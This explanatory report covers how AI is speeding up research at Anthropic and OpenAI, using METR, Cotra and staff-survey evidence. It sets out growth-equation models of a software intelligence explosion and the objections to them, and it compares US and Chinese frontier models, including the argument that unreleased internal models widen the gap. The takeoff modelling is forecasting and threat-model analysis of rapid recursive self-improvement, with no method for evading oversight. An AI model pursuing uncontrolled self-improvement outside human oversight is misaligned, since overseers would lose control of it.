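Self-reports can also err in the other direction. In February 2026, Anthropic used a staff survey as part of its case that Claude Opus 4.6 was not dangerously good at automating research. METR (2026) reviewed that case and said the survey gave little evidence about the risk, because the sample was small, the answer options were too coarse and the questions were poorly framed. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, but for other reasons, such as its own tests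 of the model.

It is often unclear what people mean when they say AI makes staff "4 times" as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposes a strict meaning, under which Anthropic would be indifferent between keeping its AI and giving it up for technical staff who did four hours of work, including meetings and thinking, in every hour. Greenblatt considered an uplift of 4 in this sense very unlikely in spring 2026. An employee who finished one programming task in a quarter of the usual time could honestly have answered "4" without meaning this.

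Counting output doesn't rely on people's memory, but it can mislead in other ways. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that each engineer was contributing eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026. It called this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the real gain, because the count ignores quality. The share of code that AI writes is also a poor guide to speed. By August 2026 Claude was writing a "large majority" of Anthropic's new production code, according to Benzinga (2026), yet the company still didn't believe that AI had doubled the pace of its research.

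These problems do little to undermine METR's doubling, which comes mainly from how fast the models improved, not how fast people felt they were working. But they weaken the most obvious support for Cotra's 10, and they affect METR's attribution of 80 percent to AI insofar as it relies on interviews.

### Evidence from OpenAI

METR's assessment covers only Anthropic. In September, OpenAI gave its own account of how AI was speeding up its research (Kahn 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). At the same time, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned that faster progress was creating new dangers, and he wanted AI companies to slow down voluntarily and governments to make safety rules mandatory. Because Pachocki sees OpenAI's internal results, his warning is some evidence that AI is speeding up research there too, but it doesn't show by how much. OpenAI's count of agent-workdays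 doesn't show this either, because it measures how much the agents run, not how fast the models improve.

### Whether the acceleration will continue

The evidence that progress at Anthropic has sped up is fairly strong, and AI is probably a large part of the reason. It is less clear whether progress will keep speeding up. METR's main analysis compares the average rate before October 2025 with the average rate afterwards, so a pace that doubled once and then stayed there would give much the same result as a pace that was still rising. After the acceleration of 2024, the best ECI score rose along a nearly straight line for well over a year.

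METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year, according to Lorica (2026) in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. But Anthropic redacted the details, and METR published no forecasts for future models. In July, before the assessment began, METR (2026) had listed several ways an acceleration could fizzle out. Developers could run short of data, or of chips for training, experiments or running the models. AI could also turn out to be improving mainly at algorithms or research, and not at other kinds of work. METR didn't find the evidence for any of these overwhelming, and said it couldn't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

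The doubling counts against the view, held by some economists, that extra research labour achieves very little without extra chips. Davidson thinks that Anthropic's experience rules out the strongest versions of this view, because a great deal of extra labour seems to have sped up progress without a matching increase in computing power. But he has always found it more plausible that chips would become the limit somewhat later. Some better algorithms may also work only in larger models, so finding them would require larger training runs.

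The next doubling could be much harder, according to Cotra's arithmetic. For AI progress to go from twice its old pace to four times, with training computation still growing as before, algorithms would have to improve 5.5 to 7 times as fast as they originally did. That would require a labour uplift equal to the square of this speedup, or about 30 to 49, before any allowance for problems getting harder. AI could conceivably supply this, since a company can run more copies of a model far more easily than it can hire people. But a doubling that has already happened is only weak evidence that AI will supply enough labour for the next one.

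The next year's data may also be hard to interpret. Anthropic said in August that its most concrete tests were beginning to saturate, meaning that models score too high for the tests to measure further improvement. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure in public models too. An index built from such tests could level off while the models kept getting better. Anthropic's delay in training its next model could also slow the rise in its scores in early 2027, even if AI is speeding up research more than ever by then.

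## Models of how fast AI could go from expert level to superintelligence

METR's assessment of Anthropic measured people doing research with AI's help. Most models of takeoff start later, once AI can do all of that research itself as well as a human expert. They usually hold the number of chips fixed and estimate whether progress would keep accelerating through better software alone, a scenario economists call a software intelligence explosion. Software gets most of the attention because a company can use a better AI model for research almost at once, while better chips take years of manufacturing and construction.

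### The growth equation

Most of these models start from one equation:

dA/dt = k × A^r

A measures how capable AI is, or how efficiently it uses its chips. The left side is the speed at which A rises, k sets the initial speed, and r determines how the speed changes as AI improves. Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, k × A^(r − 1), which can rise, stay constant or fall as A increases.

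If r is below 1, AI keeps improving, but each doubling of A takes longer than the last. If r is exactly 1, every doubling takes the same time and growth is exponential. If r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, always by the same proportion, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time, just as the sum 1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ and so on never exceeds 2.

To find that time, rearrange the equation to give the time AI needs for each small gain, dt = dA / (k × A^r). Adding up these times from A = 1 to infinity gives

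t = 1 / (k × (r − 1))

Suppose A would double in one year at its initial growth rate. Then k is the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69. A becomes infinite after 7.2 years if r is 1.2, and after 2.9 years if r is 1.5.

| r | Tenfold gain | Thousandfold gain | Millionfold gain | Infinite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6.2 years | 88 years | 2,900 years | Never |
| 1 | 3.3 years | 10 years | 20 years | Never |
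| 1.2 | 2.7 years | 5.4 years | 6.8 years | 7.2 years |
| 1.5 | 2.0 years | 2.8 years | 2.9 years | 2.9 years |

The value of r matters enormously in the long run but little at first. An r of 1.2 brings the tenfold gain only eight months earlier than an r of 1, so the two would be hard to distinguish using early data.

Ord isn't sure that anyone in the field expects A to become infinite in reality. The date is still useful, because by then something the equation leaves out, such as a physical limit, must be limiting A's growth.

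### Where r comes from

The value of r comes from the economics of research. In 1995 the economist Charles Jones proposed an equation for how research produces new technology:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

L is the amount of research labour and δ is how productive each researcher is. The exponent λ gives the returns to extra labour, and is below 1 if researchers working at the same time duplicate one another's efforts. The exponent β is the rate at which ideas get harder to find. With a fixed number of human researchers, A has an exponent of 1 − β, which is below 1, so the growth rate falls. Many industries have needed more and more researchers to keep progress steady.

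Automation changes this because better AI is also more research labour. If AI does all the research, L equals the computing power C multiplied by the efficiency A. Substituting C × A for L gives

dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1 + λ − β)

So r is 1 + λ − β, and progress explodes if λ is larger than β. For example, if λ is 0.7 and β is 0.5, r is 1.2.

Some authors use r for the ratio λ/β instead. The ratio exceeds 1 exactly when the exponent does, but the two can be quite different numbers. In the example just given, the ratio is 1.4, and using it as the exponent in the growth equation would give a blow-up after 3.6 years instead of 7.2. Here r always means the exponent, and λ/β is called the *returns ratio*.

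The returns ratio is popular because researchers can estimate it from historical data. When progress is steady, growth in research labour just offsets ideas getting harder to find, so the ratio equals the growth rate of A divided by the growth rate of research effort. If efficiency triples in a year while research effort doubles, the ratio is ln 3 / ln 2, or about 1.6.

### Estimates of the returns ratio

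Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, found that AI software was probably improving faster than the research effort behind it was growing. If so, the first AI that can fully automate AI development might produce far more advanced AI within months, on the same chips.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, collected the published estimates and added one of his own.

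| What the estimate covers | Central returns ratio | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Several kinds of software (Eth and Davidson) | None given | 1 to 4 |
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Computer vision, first estimate | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Computer vision, second estimate | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Cost of running language models (Tadepalli) | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

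Most of the central estimates are above 1, but most of the ranges extend below 1. The estimates also rest on crude data. For example, the estimate for language models measures research effort by counting the people who have published papers in the field.

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, worked out what such numbers would imply. Their coauthors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark. They averaged estimates from three areas of AI research, which gave a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, so r is 1.39. They assumed that software improvements double training efficiency every 4.5 months at the start. On these assumptions, each doubling takes 76 percent as long as the last, and after about 17 months progress is ten times today's pace.

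A λ of 1.40 is odd because it means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles progress, whereas Jones's equation normally keeps λ at or below 1. Steady historical growth determines only the ratio of λ to β, so lowering both in proportion fits the same history. With λ at 1 and the same ratio, reaching the tenfold pace takes about 23 months instead of 17. The difference is fairly small, but it shows that a returns ratio alone doesn't determine how long an explosion takes.

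The 17-month figure also leaves out any jump in speed at full automation. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens (pieces of text) a day, and that a day of research takes an AI about 500,000 tokens. That is enough for 20 million AI researchers, with an uncertainty range of 2 million to 200 million, whereas the leading companies employ thousands of people. But millions of AI researchers would also need computers to run their experiments on.

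### Whether experiments would run short of chips

The most serious objection to a software explosion is that extra research labour may not achieve much without extra chips to run experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 90 percent of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and 10 percent to final training runs.

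One can see the effect by returning to Cotra's assumption that labour and computing power for experiments count equally. With the chips fixed, multiplying the labour by 100 multiplies the effective research input by only 10. That halves λ, and so it halves the returns ratio. The estimates that Chan and colleagues use run from 1.2 to 1.9, and they would become 0.6 to 0.95, so the explosion would fizzle on every one of them. (This assumes that staff and experimental computing grew at the same rate in the past. Cunningham and colleagues put both at about threefold a year.)

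The main reply is that better algorithms also reduce the computation that experiments need. If a new method halves the computation needed to train a model, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of the same quality. Effective computing power for experiments then grows along with the AI workforce, and the full returns ratio applies again.

This reply works only if small experiments are informative enough. Suppose a method has to be tested on something close to the company's best model before anyone can trust it. Better algorithms make those tests more efficient, but the company also uses the algorithms to build a more ambitious best model, so it can run no more full-scale tests than before. Chan and colleagues report that, on the limited data available, a software explosion isn't possible if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. It is unclear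 whether they do. Researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, and millions of AI researchers might find better ways to do this or choose methods that need less testing.

A related problem is that some algorithms work well only at large scale. The transformer, for example, gives large gains when a developer trains with a lot of computation, but fairly small ones otherwise. Automated researchers could therefore find excellent methods that their company doesn't have enough chips to use. Historical estimates of the returns ratio are also probably too high, because some of the progress attributed to research effort depended on the growing supply of chips. But companies may have found methods that suit large scale mainly because they were scaling up. If chips became the constraint, researchers could look for methods that suit a fixed supply.

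Some omissions make the models underestimate how fast AI could improve. Most estimates leave out improvements made to an AI system after its main training, and counting researchers ignores how good they are. If even a very large number of mediocre researchers can't replace one brilliant one, making AI smarter would speed up research more than the models estimate.

### The time for one trip round the loop

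The growth equation treats improvement as continuous, as though each tiny gain immediately helped to produce the next. In practice, AI has to design a successor, which people or AI then have to train and test before it can do any research. Ord calls the time this cycle takes the *generation time* and shows that it changes what an explosion can look like.

If each generation takes six months and adds A² to A, then A grows from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million in two and a half years. This is faster than any exponential, but A is still finite at every date because only a finite number of generations fit into any period. The continuous equation with the same numbers reaches infinity after six months, when the step-by-step version has only doubled.

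A can become infinite in a finite time only if the generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough. If generations take 1 year, then ½, then ¼, and so on, infinitely many of them fit into two years. If they take 1 year, then ½, then ⅓, then ¼, and so on, the total time grows without limit, so A never becomes infinite. Ord proves that the size of the gain from each generation hardly matters. Adding just 1 to A each time is enough if the generation time shrinks fast enough, and no gain, however large, is enough if it doesn't.

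The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described an explosion of the first kind in 1985. Computing speeds were doubling about every two years, and if AI did the work of improving computers, each doubling would make the AI itself twice as fast. The first doubling would take two years, the second one year and the third six months, so computing speed would become infinite after four years. Real chip factories can't speed up like that. Ord thinks it very unlikely that the time taken by any important loop in AI research can shrink towards zero. Designing new chipmaking machines takes decades, and designing a better training method takes months. Rewriting the software around a fixed model can take seconds, but the possible improvements soon run out.

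Training runs are the clearest example of a step that could limit the pace, because they can take three months or more. In Chan and colleagues' calculation, efficiency doubles about every two weeks when progress is ten times as fast as at the start. To keep up that pace with three-month training runs, each generation would have to be about 100 times as efficient as the last, compared with about 1.6 times at the initial pace. A company could shorten the runs by training more efficiently, or keep improving one model after its main training. Chan and colleagues don't know how much either would help.

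Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, reaches a similar limit by treating improvements like infections. An improvement in AI's research ability leads to further improvements in the next development cycle, and the process amplifies itself if these more than make up for research getting harder. If each cycle takes six months and multiplies the effect by 1.5, the effect grows at most 2.25-fold in a year, however much research the company does. More chips or staff can speed up progress in the model without making it self-amplifying, so fast progress alone isn't evidence of self-amplification. Rising difficulty can also end self-amplification after it has begun.

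Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* objects that research also has steps that people or AI must do in order. A thousand researchers can test a thousand ideas at once, but they can't start on the follow-up to an experiment that hasn't finished. The standard equation allows unlimited labour to produce unlimited progress immediately, and economists have checked it only against research that was growing by a few percent a year.

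Ord expects growth to accelerate from its human-driven rate as AI shortens the time between AI generations. Once that time can't fall any further, growth settles into a much faster exponential and eventually levels off. Progress therefore never becomes infinite, but takeoff could still be fast. Even if AI only made research ten times as fast and the pace then stayed constant, a decade of ordinary progress would happen every year.

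### More automated tasks on the same chips

The models above assume that AI already does all the research. Tadepalli asks what happens while AI is still taking over the tasks one by one, and separates two kinds of progress. *Capability* is the share of research tasks that AI can do. *Efficiency* is how much work it does per chip on those tasks. An explosion needs both to improve quickly enough, because neither can replace the other.

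If only efficiency improves, people become the bottleneck. When AI does 90 percent of the tasks at almost no cost, all the human staff can move to the remaining 10 percent, but if nothing can substitute for those tasks, research goes at most ten times as fast. If only capability improves, the company is limited by its supply of AI labour. For example, a company with enough chips for a million AI researchers gets no more researchers by teaching them the remaining tasks, and each task gets a smaller share of the million.

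Tadepalli finds that capability is probably rising fast enough. He bases this on METR's time horizons. Assuming that AI automates shorter tasks first, he calculates that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 percent of the research work still left to people. Efficiency is much closer to the threshold. It has been rising about 2.5-fold a year while research staff have grown about 2.4-fold, which gives his returns ratio of 1.07.

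Tadepalli then ran the model 200,000 times with inputs drawn from the published ranges, and an explosion happened in 49 percent of the runs. He warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion, because the data are too poor to estimate one. His model also leaves out the chips that companies need for experiments and training, so it doesn't address the compute objection. The more useful result is that efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80 percent of the runs. No explosion happened in the fifth of runs where efficiency grew slowest, while 85 percent of the fifth where it grew fastest had one.

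### Whether the loop already sustains itself

Cunningham and colleagues tried to find out how close AI research is to the threshold. They call an acceleration *self-sustaining* if it would continue without growth in staff, chips or other outside inputs. This is a stricter test than METR's doubling at Anthropic, which happened while the company was adding staff and chips.

Their calculation covers one cycle of the feedback loop. Historically, doubling efficiency has added about 4.5 points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). They assume a returns ratio of 1, with both efficiency and research effort tripling each year. For the pace to hold, the better model therefore has to double the effective research effort, which is an increase of roughly 15 percent for each ECI point.

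The actual figure seems to be lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above the model that Anthropic released with its first coding agent in February 2025, when AI gave little or no measurable boost to productivity. If AI now makes Anthropic's staff 4 times as productive, as they reported in April, their productivity has grown by about 9 percent for each point. The authors think even 9 percent is too high, but expect the figure to rise as AI improves.

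Later figures from Anthropic make little difference here. Its staff's estimate rose from 4 to 12 between April and October. If the company's ECI scores were rising at the 29 points a year that METR found, the estimate grew by about 8 percent per point. The comparison is rough because Anthropic uses its own version of the ECI, but it gives no sign that the loop crossed 15 percent in the autumn.

The 15 percent threshold is uncertain because it depends on how fast algorithms become more efficient. Cunningham and colleagues used an estimate of threefold a year, but they also cite one of tenfold. With the tenfold estimate and the same growth in research effort, the threshold falls to about 7 percent, and AI research would already be past it. Tadepalli's results also depend on how fast algorithms improve.

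Even a self-sustaining loop might not lead directly to superintelligence. Like Tadepalli, Cunningham and colleagues question whether progress in AI research would carry over to other kinds of work, and they think AI is more likely to accelerate first at tasks with easily checked answers. AI could also speed up progress only temporarily. If two processes each use half of a company's chips and AI cuts one's chip use to almost nothing, overall efficiency about doubles, then stops rising until AI can improve the other process.

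### Loops that include chips and the economy

Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* (2025) gives Davidson's rough estimates of the chance that each of three feedback loops could sustain an acceleration by itself: 50 percent for software, 65 percent for chip technology and 80 percent for chip production. The loops that are more likely to work are also slower, because people or robots have to build factories.

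*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) puts these loops into a model of the whole economy. Advances in one kind of research help the others, and higher output funds more research and more chips. In the paper's simulation, fully automating software research and automating 5 percent of the work in other sectors produces a singularity within six years. This result holds even if some tasks are hard to automate, provided that AI takes over the rest fast enough.

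This is the best answer to the compute objection for a takeoff lasting several years, because the supply of chips is no longer fixed. It doesn't help much with a takeoff that is supposed to last six months. Growth in the simulation also becomes infinite in a finite time, which Ord argues can't happen if each cycle of the loop takes a minimum time, so six years is better read as the point when growth would become extremely fast.

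The estimates in this literature are less independent than the number of papers suggests. Davidson co-wrote the main arguments of both 2025 Forethought papers, or their successors, and also co-wrote Chan and colleagues' article. That article uses estimates by Parker Whitfill, who co-wrote Cunningham and colleagues' paper. Much of the agreement between the estimates comes from applying the same equation to the same few data sets.

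### How long a takeoff could last

Estimating takeoff length from these models also requires guessing how much A must rise between a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) and superintelligence. Nobody knows, partly because A usually measures efficiency. A millionfold gain in efficiency could mean a million times as many expert-level researchers, without any of them being smarter. Ord calls this a labour explosion and thinks it gives something of a lower bound, since AI could also spend some effort on becoming more intelligent.

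The table starts with software efficiency doubling in 4.5 months, as in Chan and colleagues' calculation, and keeps the number of chips fixed.

| r | Thousandfold gain | Millionfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5 years | 16 years |
| 1 | 4 years | 7.5 years |
| 1.2 | 2.2 years | 2.7 years |
| 1.39 | 1.5 years | 1.6 years |

All of these times would be shorter if automation sped up research immediately. A threefold jump on the first day would cut the time in the last row to about six months. The times for an r of 1 or less are probably too long, because companies would keep buying chips. A minimum time per generation doesn't necessarily add much delay. If every generation takes three months and is ten times as efficient as the last, a millionfold gain takes only 18 months.

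The models support takeoffs lasting from several months to more than a decade. The central estimates put r slightly above 1, which suggests one and a half to three years, but a real shortage of chips for experiments would push r below 1. The upper limit on A is also very uncertain. For *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* (2025), Davidson and Tom Houlden asked various people how far efficiency could rise beyond that of the human brain. One of them later conceded that the true uncertainty was much wider than their simulations allowed for, and that they should have given more weight to very large explosions.

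Better data would narrow the range, and AI companies already have most of it. Tadepalli calculates that knowing the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion happens in his model, compared with 24 percent for all the other inputs together. Companies could publish how much computation they used to train their recent models, which outsiders have had to guess since 2024. They could also publish how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and running AI researchers. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on spending to run AI researchers, although OpenAI has said that the share of its research computing used for internal coding agents grew 100-fold in six months.

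Ord proposes that companies report their generation times, especially for the main training run and the reinforcement learning that follows it. If these times stopped falling while AI did a growing share of the research, that would be good evidence of a floor on generation times. He warns that no measurement over a limited period can prove or rule out an explosion, because the returns could change later.

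The compute objection is the hardest to settle. The ideal test would give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power, but this would be very expensive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a cheaper version that uses AI labour instead of people. An even cheaper option is for companies to ask their research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the chips, or twice both.

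## How far apart the leading developers are

If takeoff lasts months rather than years, a lead of a few months at the start could matter a great deal. In late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI are roughly level and ahead of everyone else. The best Chinese models are probably four to nine months behind the best released American models. Nobody outside the companies knows how much their unreleased models would add to that gap.

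### The American companies

The scores below come from Epoch AI's data up to the start of August 2026. The last column shows each developer's distance from the top score divided by the ECI's usual pace of 14 points a year.

| Developer | Best model | Released | ECI score | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | 162.5 | 0 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 April 2026 | 161.7 | 0.7 |
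| Moonshot (China) | Kimi K3 | 16 July 2026 | 157.3 | 4.4 |
| Alibaba (China) | Qwen 3.8 Max | 2 August 2026 | 156.4 | 5.2 |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 February 2026 | 154.6 | 6.7 |
| xAI (part of SpaceX) | Grok 4.5 | 8 July 2026 | 153.9 | 7.4 |

The difference between Anthropic's and OpenAI's scores is too small to be meaningful, since each score could be off by about three points. In another version of Epoch's data, GPT-5.5 Pro is slightly ahead. Google and xAI scored lower than both Chinese companies, so the American lead in August came from Anthropic and OpenAI alone.

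Epoch AI found that OpenAI's GPT-4 topped the index for about a year from March 2023, and that no model since has stayed there for much more than three months. Companies keep the lead longer than models do, because the new leader is often from the same company as the old one. Going by release dates, OpenAI was first from April to November 2025 and again from December 2025 to June 2026, with Google ahead for three weeks in between.

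By November both leaders had moved far beyond their August scores. According to *The Epoch Brief*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on 9 November, five points above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Eight days later Epoch reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly matched that score. Five points is about four months of progress at the old pace, and OpenAI made it up in about a week. Gaps this size between the two companies probably depend more on which company released a model most recently than on whose research is ahead.

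Google has since released Gemini 4, so its August figure is probably out of date. xAI still seems to be well behind. According to International Business Times UK, Musk said on 10 November that xAI's next model, Grok 4.8, was "not as good" as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and predicted that Grok 5 would pass Opus 5.5 within two or three months. Opus 5.5 dates from September and isn't Anthropic's best model, so even if he is right, xAI will have been at least four months behind Anthropic.

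### How points become months

Measuring a lag in months requires the date when the leader had the same score. Usually there isn't one, because the best score jumps when a company releases a new model. Kimi K3 scored 157.3 in July, but the best American score had jumped from 156.2 (GPT-5.3 Codex, 5 February) to 158.6 (GPT-5.4 Pro, 5 March). Kimi K3 was therefore 4.4 months behind counting from the March model, or 5.3 months counting from the February model. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 points out that the first method underestimates the lag and the second overestimates it, and prefers to fit a smooth line to each side's releases and compare the lines.

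Fitted lines depend less on any one release date, but they require an assumption about how fast the leader is improving. A faster pace makes the same gap in points equal to fewer months. Kimi K3 was 5.2 points behind Claude Fable 5, which is 4.4 months at 14 points a year but only about two months at 29 points a year, the recent pace on Anthropic's own version of the index.

Error in the scores affects the estimated gap more than the choice of method does. Epoch's 90 percent interval for Kimi K3's score runs from 154.7 to 159.7. American models passed 154.7 seven months before Kimi K3 came out, and 159.7 less than three months before.

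### Chinese and open-weight models

Most of the leading Chinese models are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them. The best American models are closed, and customers can use them only through their developers or the developers' partners. The gap between open and closed models has therefore lately been almost the same as the gap between China and the United States.

Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months, according to Epoch AI. It also found that open-weight models lagged by an average of four months between January and May 2026, up from three months in an earlier study.

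The four-month figure comes from a lenient rule. For each day, Epoch took the best open model and found the latest date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. It recalculated the scores many times from random resamples of the benchmark results, and counted the open model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5 percent of them. When Epoch required the open model to have the higher score, the lag rose to six months. The average gap in scores was 8 points, or about seven months of progress at the usual pace. Epoch compares this to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which took OpenAI eight and a half months to cover. Six or seven months therefore seems a better estimate than four.

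The US government makes its own estimates at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. In May, CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated, about eight months behind. It borrowed a method that examiners use to compare students who have answered different questions. The chance that a model succeeds at a task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ))

where θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty. CAISI estimated θ for 35 models from 16 benchmarks, plotted ability against release date, and fitted a line for each country. The distance between the lines along the date axis is the lag. On CAISI's scale DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, and every 200 points triples the odds of success. On a task where DeepSeek's model had an even chance, GPT-5.5 would therefore succeed about 93 percent of the time.

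Epoch and CAISI disagree less than their headline figures suggest. Epoch gives DeepSeek V4 Pro 149.2 points, just below GPT-5's 150, and GPT-5 was also about eight months old then. Epoch's average gap is shorter partly because it gave a higher score to Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot released four days before DeepSeek's model.

The choice of test can make a bigger difference. In June the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, probably the most capable open-weight model at the time, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) measured the same model on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis.

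| Measurement of GLM-5.2 | American models it resembled | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Z.ai's own claim about coding | Between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 | 1 to 2 months |
| Artificial Analysis index | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| CAISI, hacking skills | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| CAISI, overall | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| ECI | Between GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro | 7 to 8 months |

China can look close or distant depending on which number in this table is used. This helps explain the reaction to Kimi K3 a month later. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 had beaten the best American models in tests of front-end coding, which is writing code for the parts of a website that users see. But in *On Kimi K3*, Mowshowitz noted that the model's preliminary ECI score was exactly on the existing Chinese trend line.

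### Flattering benchmarks and uneven skills

Developers can choose which results to publish, and they can train their models for well-known tests. V4 Pro looked about two months behind on the benchmarks DeepSeek selected. CAISI committed to its list of tests before seeing any results, and found that the model was eight months behind.

A lot of the difference came from tests that developers couldn't have seen. On PortBench, which CAISI keeps private, a model has to rewrite a program in another programming language. GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44. On the public SWE-bench Verified test, they scored 81 and 74. They scored 100 and 97 on one set of competition mathematics problems, but that test is too easy to separate the two models. *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the best American model was only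 2.7 percent ahead. That finding needs care for the same reason, and because a small percentage difference can still represent many months of progress.

Private tests don't always favour American models. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 1,543 points on a fully private set of realistic office tasks, second only to Claude Fable 5, which scored 1,574. If these points work like chess ratings, Fable 5 would win only about 54 percent of head-to-head comparisons. But Kimi K3 took nearly an hour per task and cost more to run than Claude Opus 4.8.

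The gap for Kimi K3 also depends heavily on the skill. The Decoder reported that it ranked first among the models tested in front-end coding but solved only about 39 percent of the hardest problems in FrontierMath, a test of expert-level mathematics, where some OpenAI and Anthropic models solved close to 90 percent. It was also weak at hacking. In their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute tested it on 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome. The strongest American models turned about 20 of the flaws into attacks that could run any code an attacker chose, while Kimi K3 didn't manage this with any of them. In a simulated break-in to a company network, it completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models.

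The gap in AI research matters most for forecasts of takeoff, but none of these tests measures it directly. Hard mathematics and long programming tasks are probably closer to AI research than website design is, and Chinese models are furthest behind in those two areas.

### Unreleased models

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project estimated from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) that Chinese AI was about four months behind American AI, but it thought the real gap was probably larger. With a four-month gap, China should already have had a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced in April, and the Project thought China had no such model.

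The hacking results support this. But Anthropic withheld Mythos from release in April, and the ECI figure compares only publicly available models with enough benchmark results. A four-month gap between released models doesn't imply that China had caught up with an unreleased American model. So the Project's objection is better evidence that the public gap leaves out unreleased models than that Epoch miscalculated it. Epoch warns that its estimate may be too low for this reason, and because open models tend to do worse on private tests.

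Suppose an American company keeps each new model to itself for three months, and a Chinese company releases its models immediately. A measured lag of six months would then be a real lag of nine. If both companies wait three months, the real lag is six months, as measured. Chinese companies may have unreleased models too, and outsiders know even less about those than about the American ones.

The part of the gap hidden from public view may be growing. Axios reported in November that Anthropic and OpenAI both had internal models far more powerful than their public ones, and that some employees doubted these could be safely released. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. If the companies did that, rivals could appear to catch up in public scores while the real gap widened.

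### When two companies find the same thing

Discoveries are another way to compare unreleased models. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a central assumption in computer science about the minimum time a computer needs to solve certain logic puzzles. OpenAI released its result on 26 October, according to *The New York Times*. Anthropic said in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* that an internal Claude model had found the core of the company's refutation on 16 October, with no human input.

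Researchers had believed the hypothesis for decades before models from OpenAI and Anthropic overturned it in the same month, which is good evidence that neither company was far ahead in this kind of mathematics. Anthropic's model found its argument before OpenAI announced anything, so Anthropic can't have followed a published proof.

Two companies solving the same problem within days of each other doesn't show that their capabilities were only days apart. One of them might have had a capable enough model for months before giving it the problem. A rumour that a rival had succeeded would also help a company a great deal, since it would then know that the problem was worth a lot of computing power. Counting only the matches would be a mistake, because some results have no match. An OpenAI system solved the Navier–Stokes problem and a mathematician using Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis,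 and neither company is known to have found the other's result independently.

The cryptography findings are weaker evidence about timing. On 5 December the two companies said in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They chose the announcement date together, so it doesn't show when either company made its discovery. They named no algorithms, so outsiders can't tell whether they found the same weaknesses. The statement does suggest that both had models capable of serious new work in cryptography by early December.

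These cases also don't rule out that Google or the Chinese developers could have done the same. A company that found a way to break widely used encryption might well keep it secret, particularly if its government asked it to.

### What keeps the gap open, and what closes it

American developers have far more money and chips than Chinese ones. The Next Web's article puts private investment in AI at $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, excluding state funding. The AI Futures Project guesses that China has about 12 percent of the world's AI computing power. The Chinese developer Z.ai had revenue of $105 million in 2025, according to CAISI, and by September 2026 Anthropic was earning more than that in a day.

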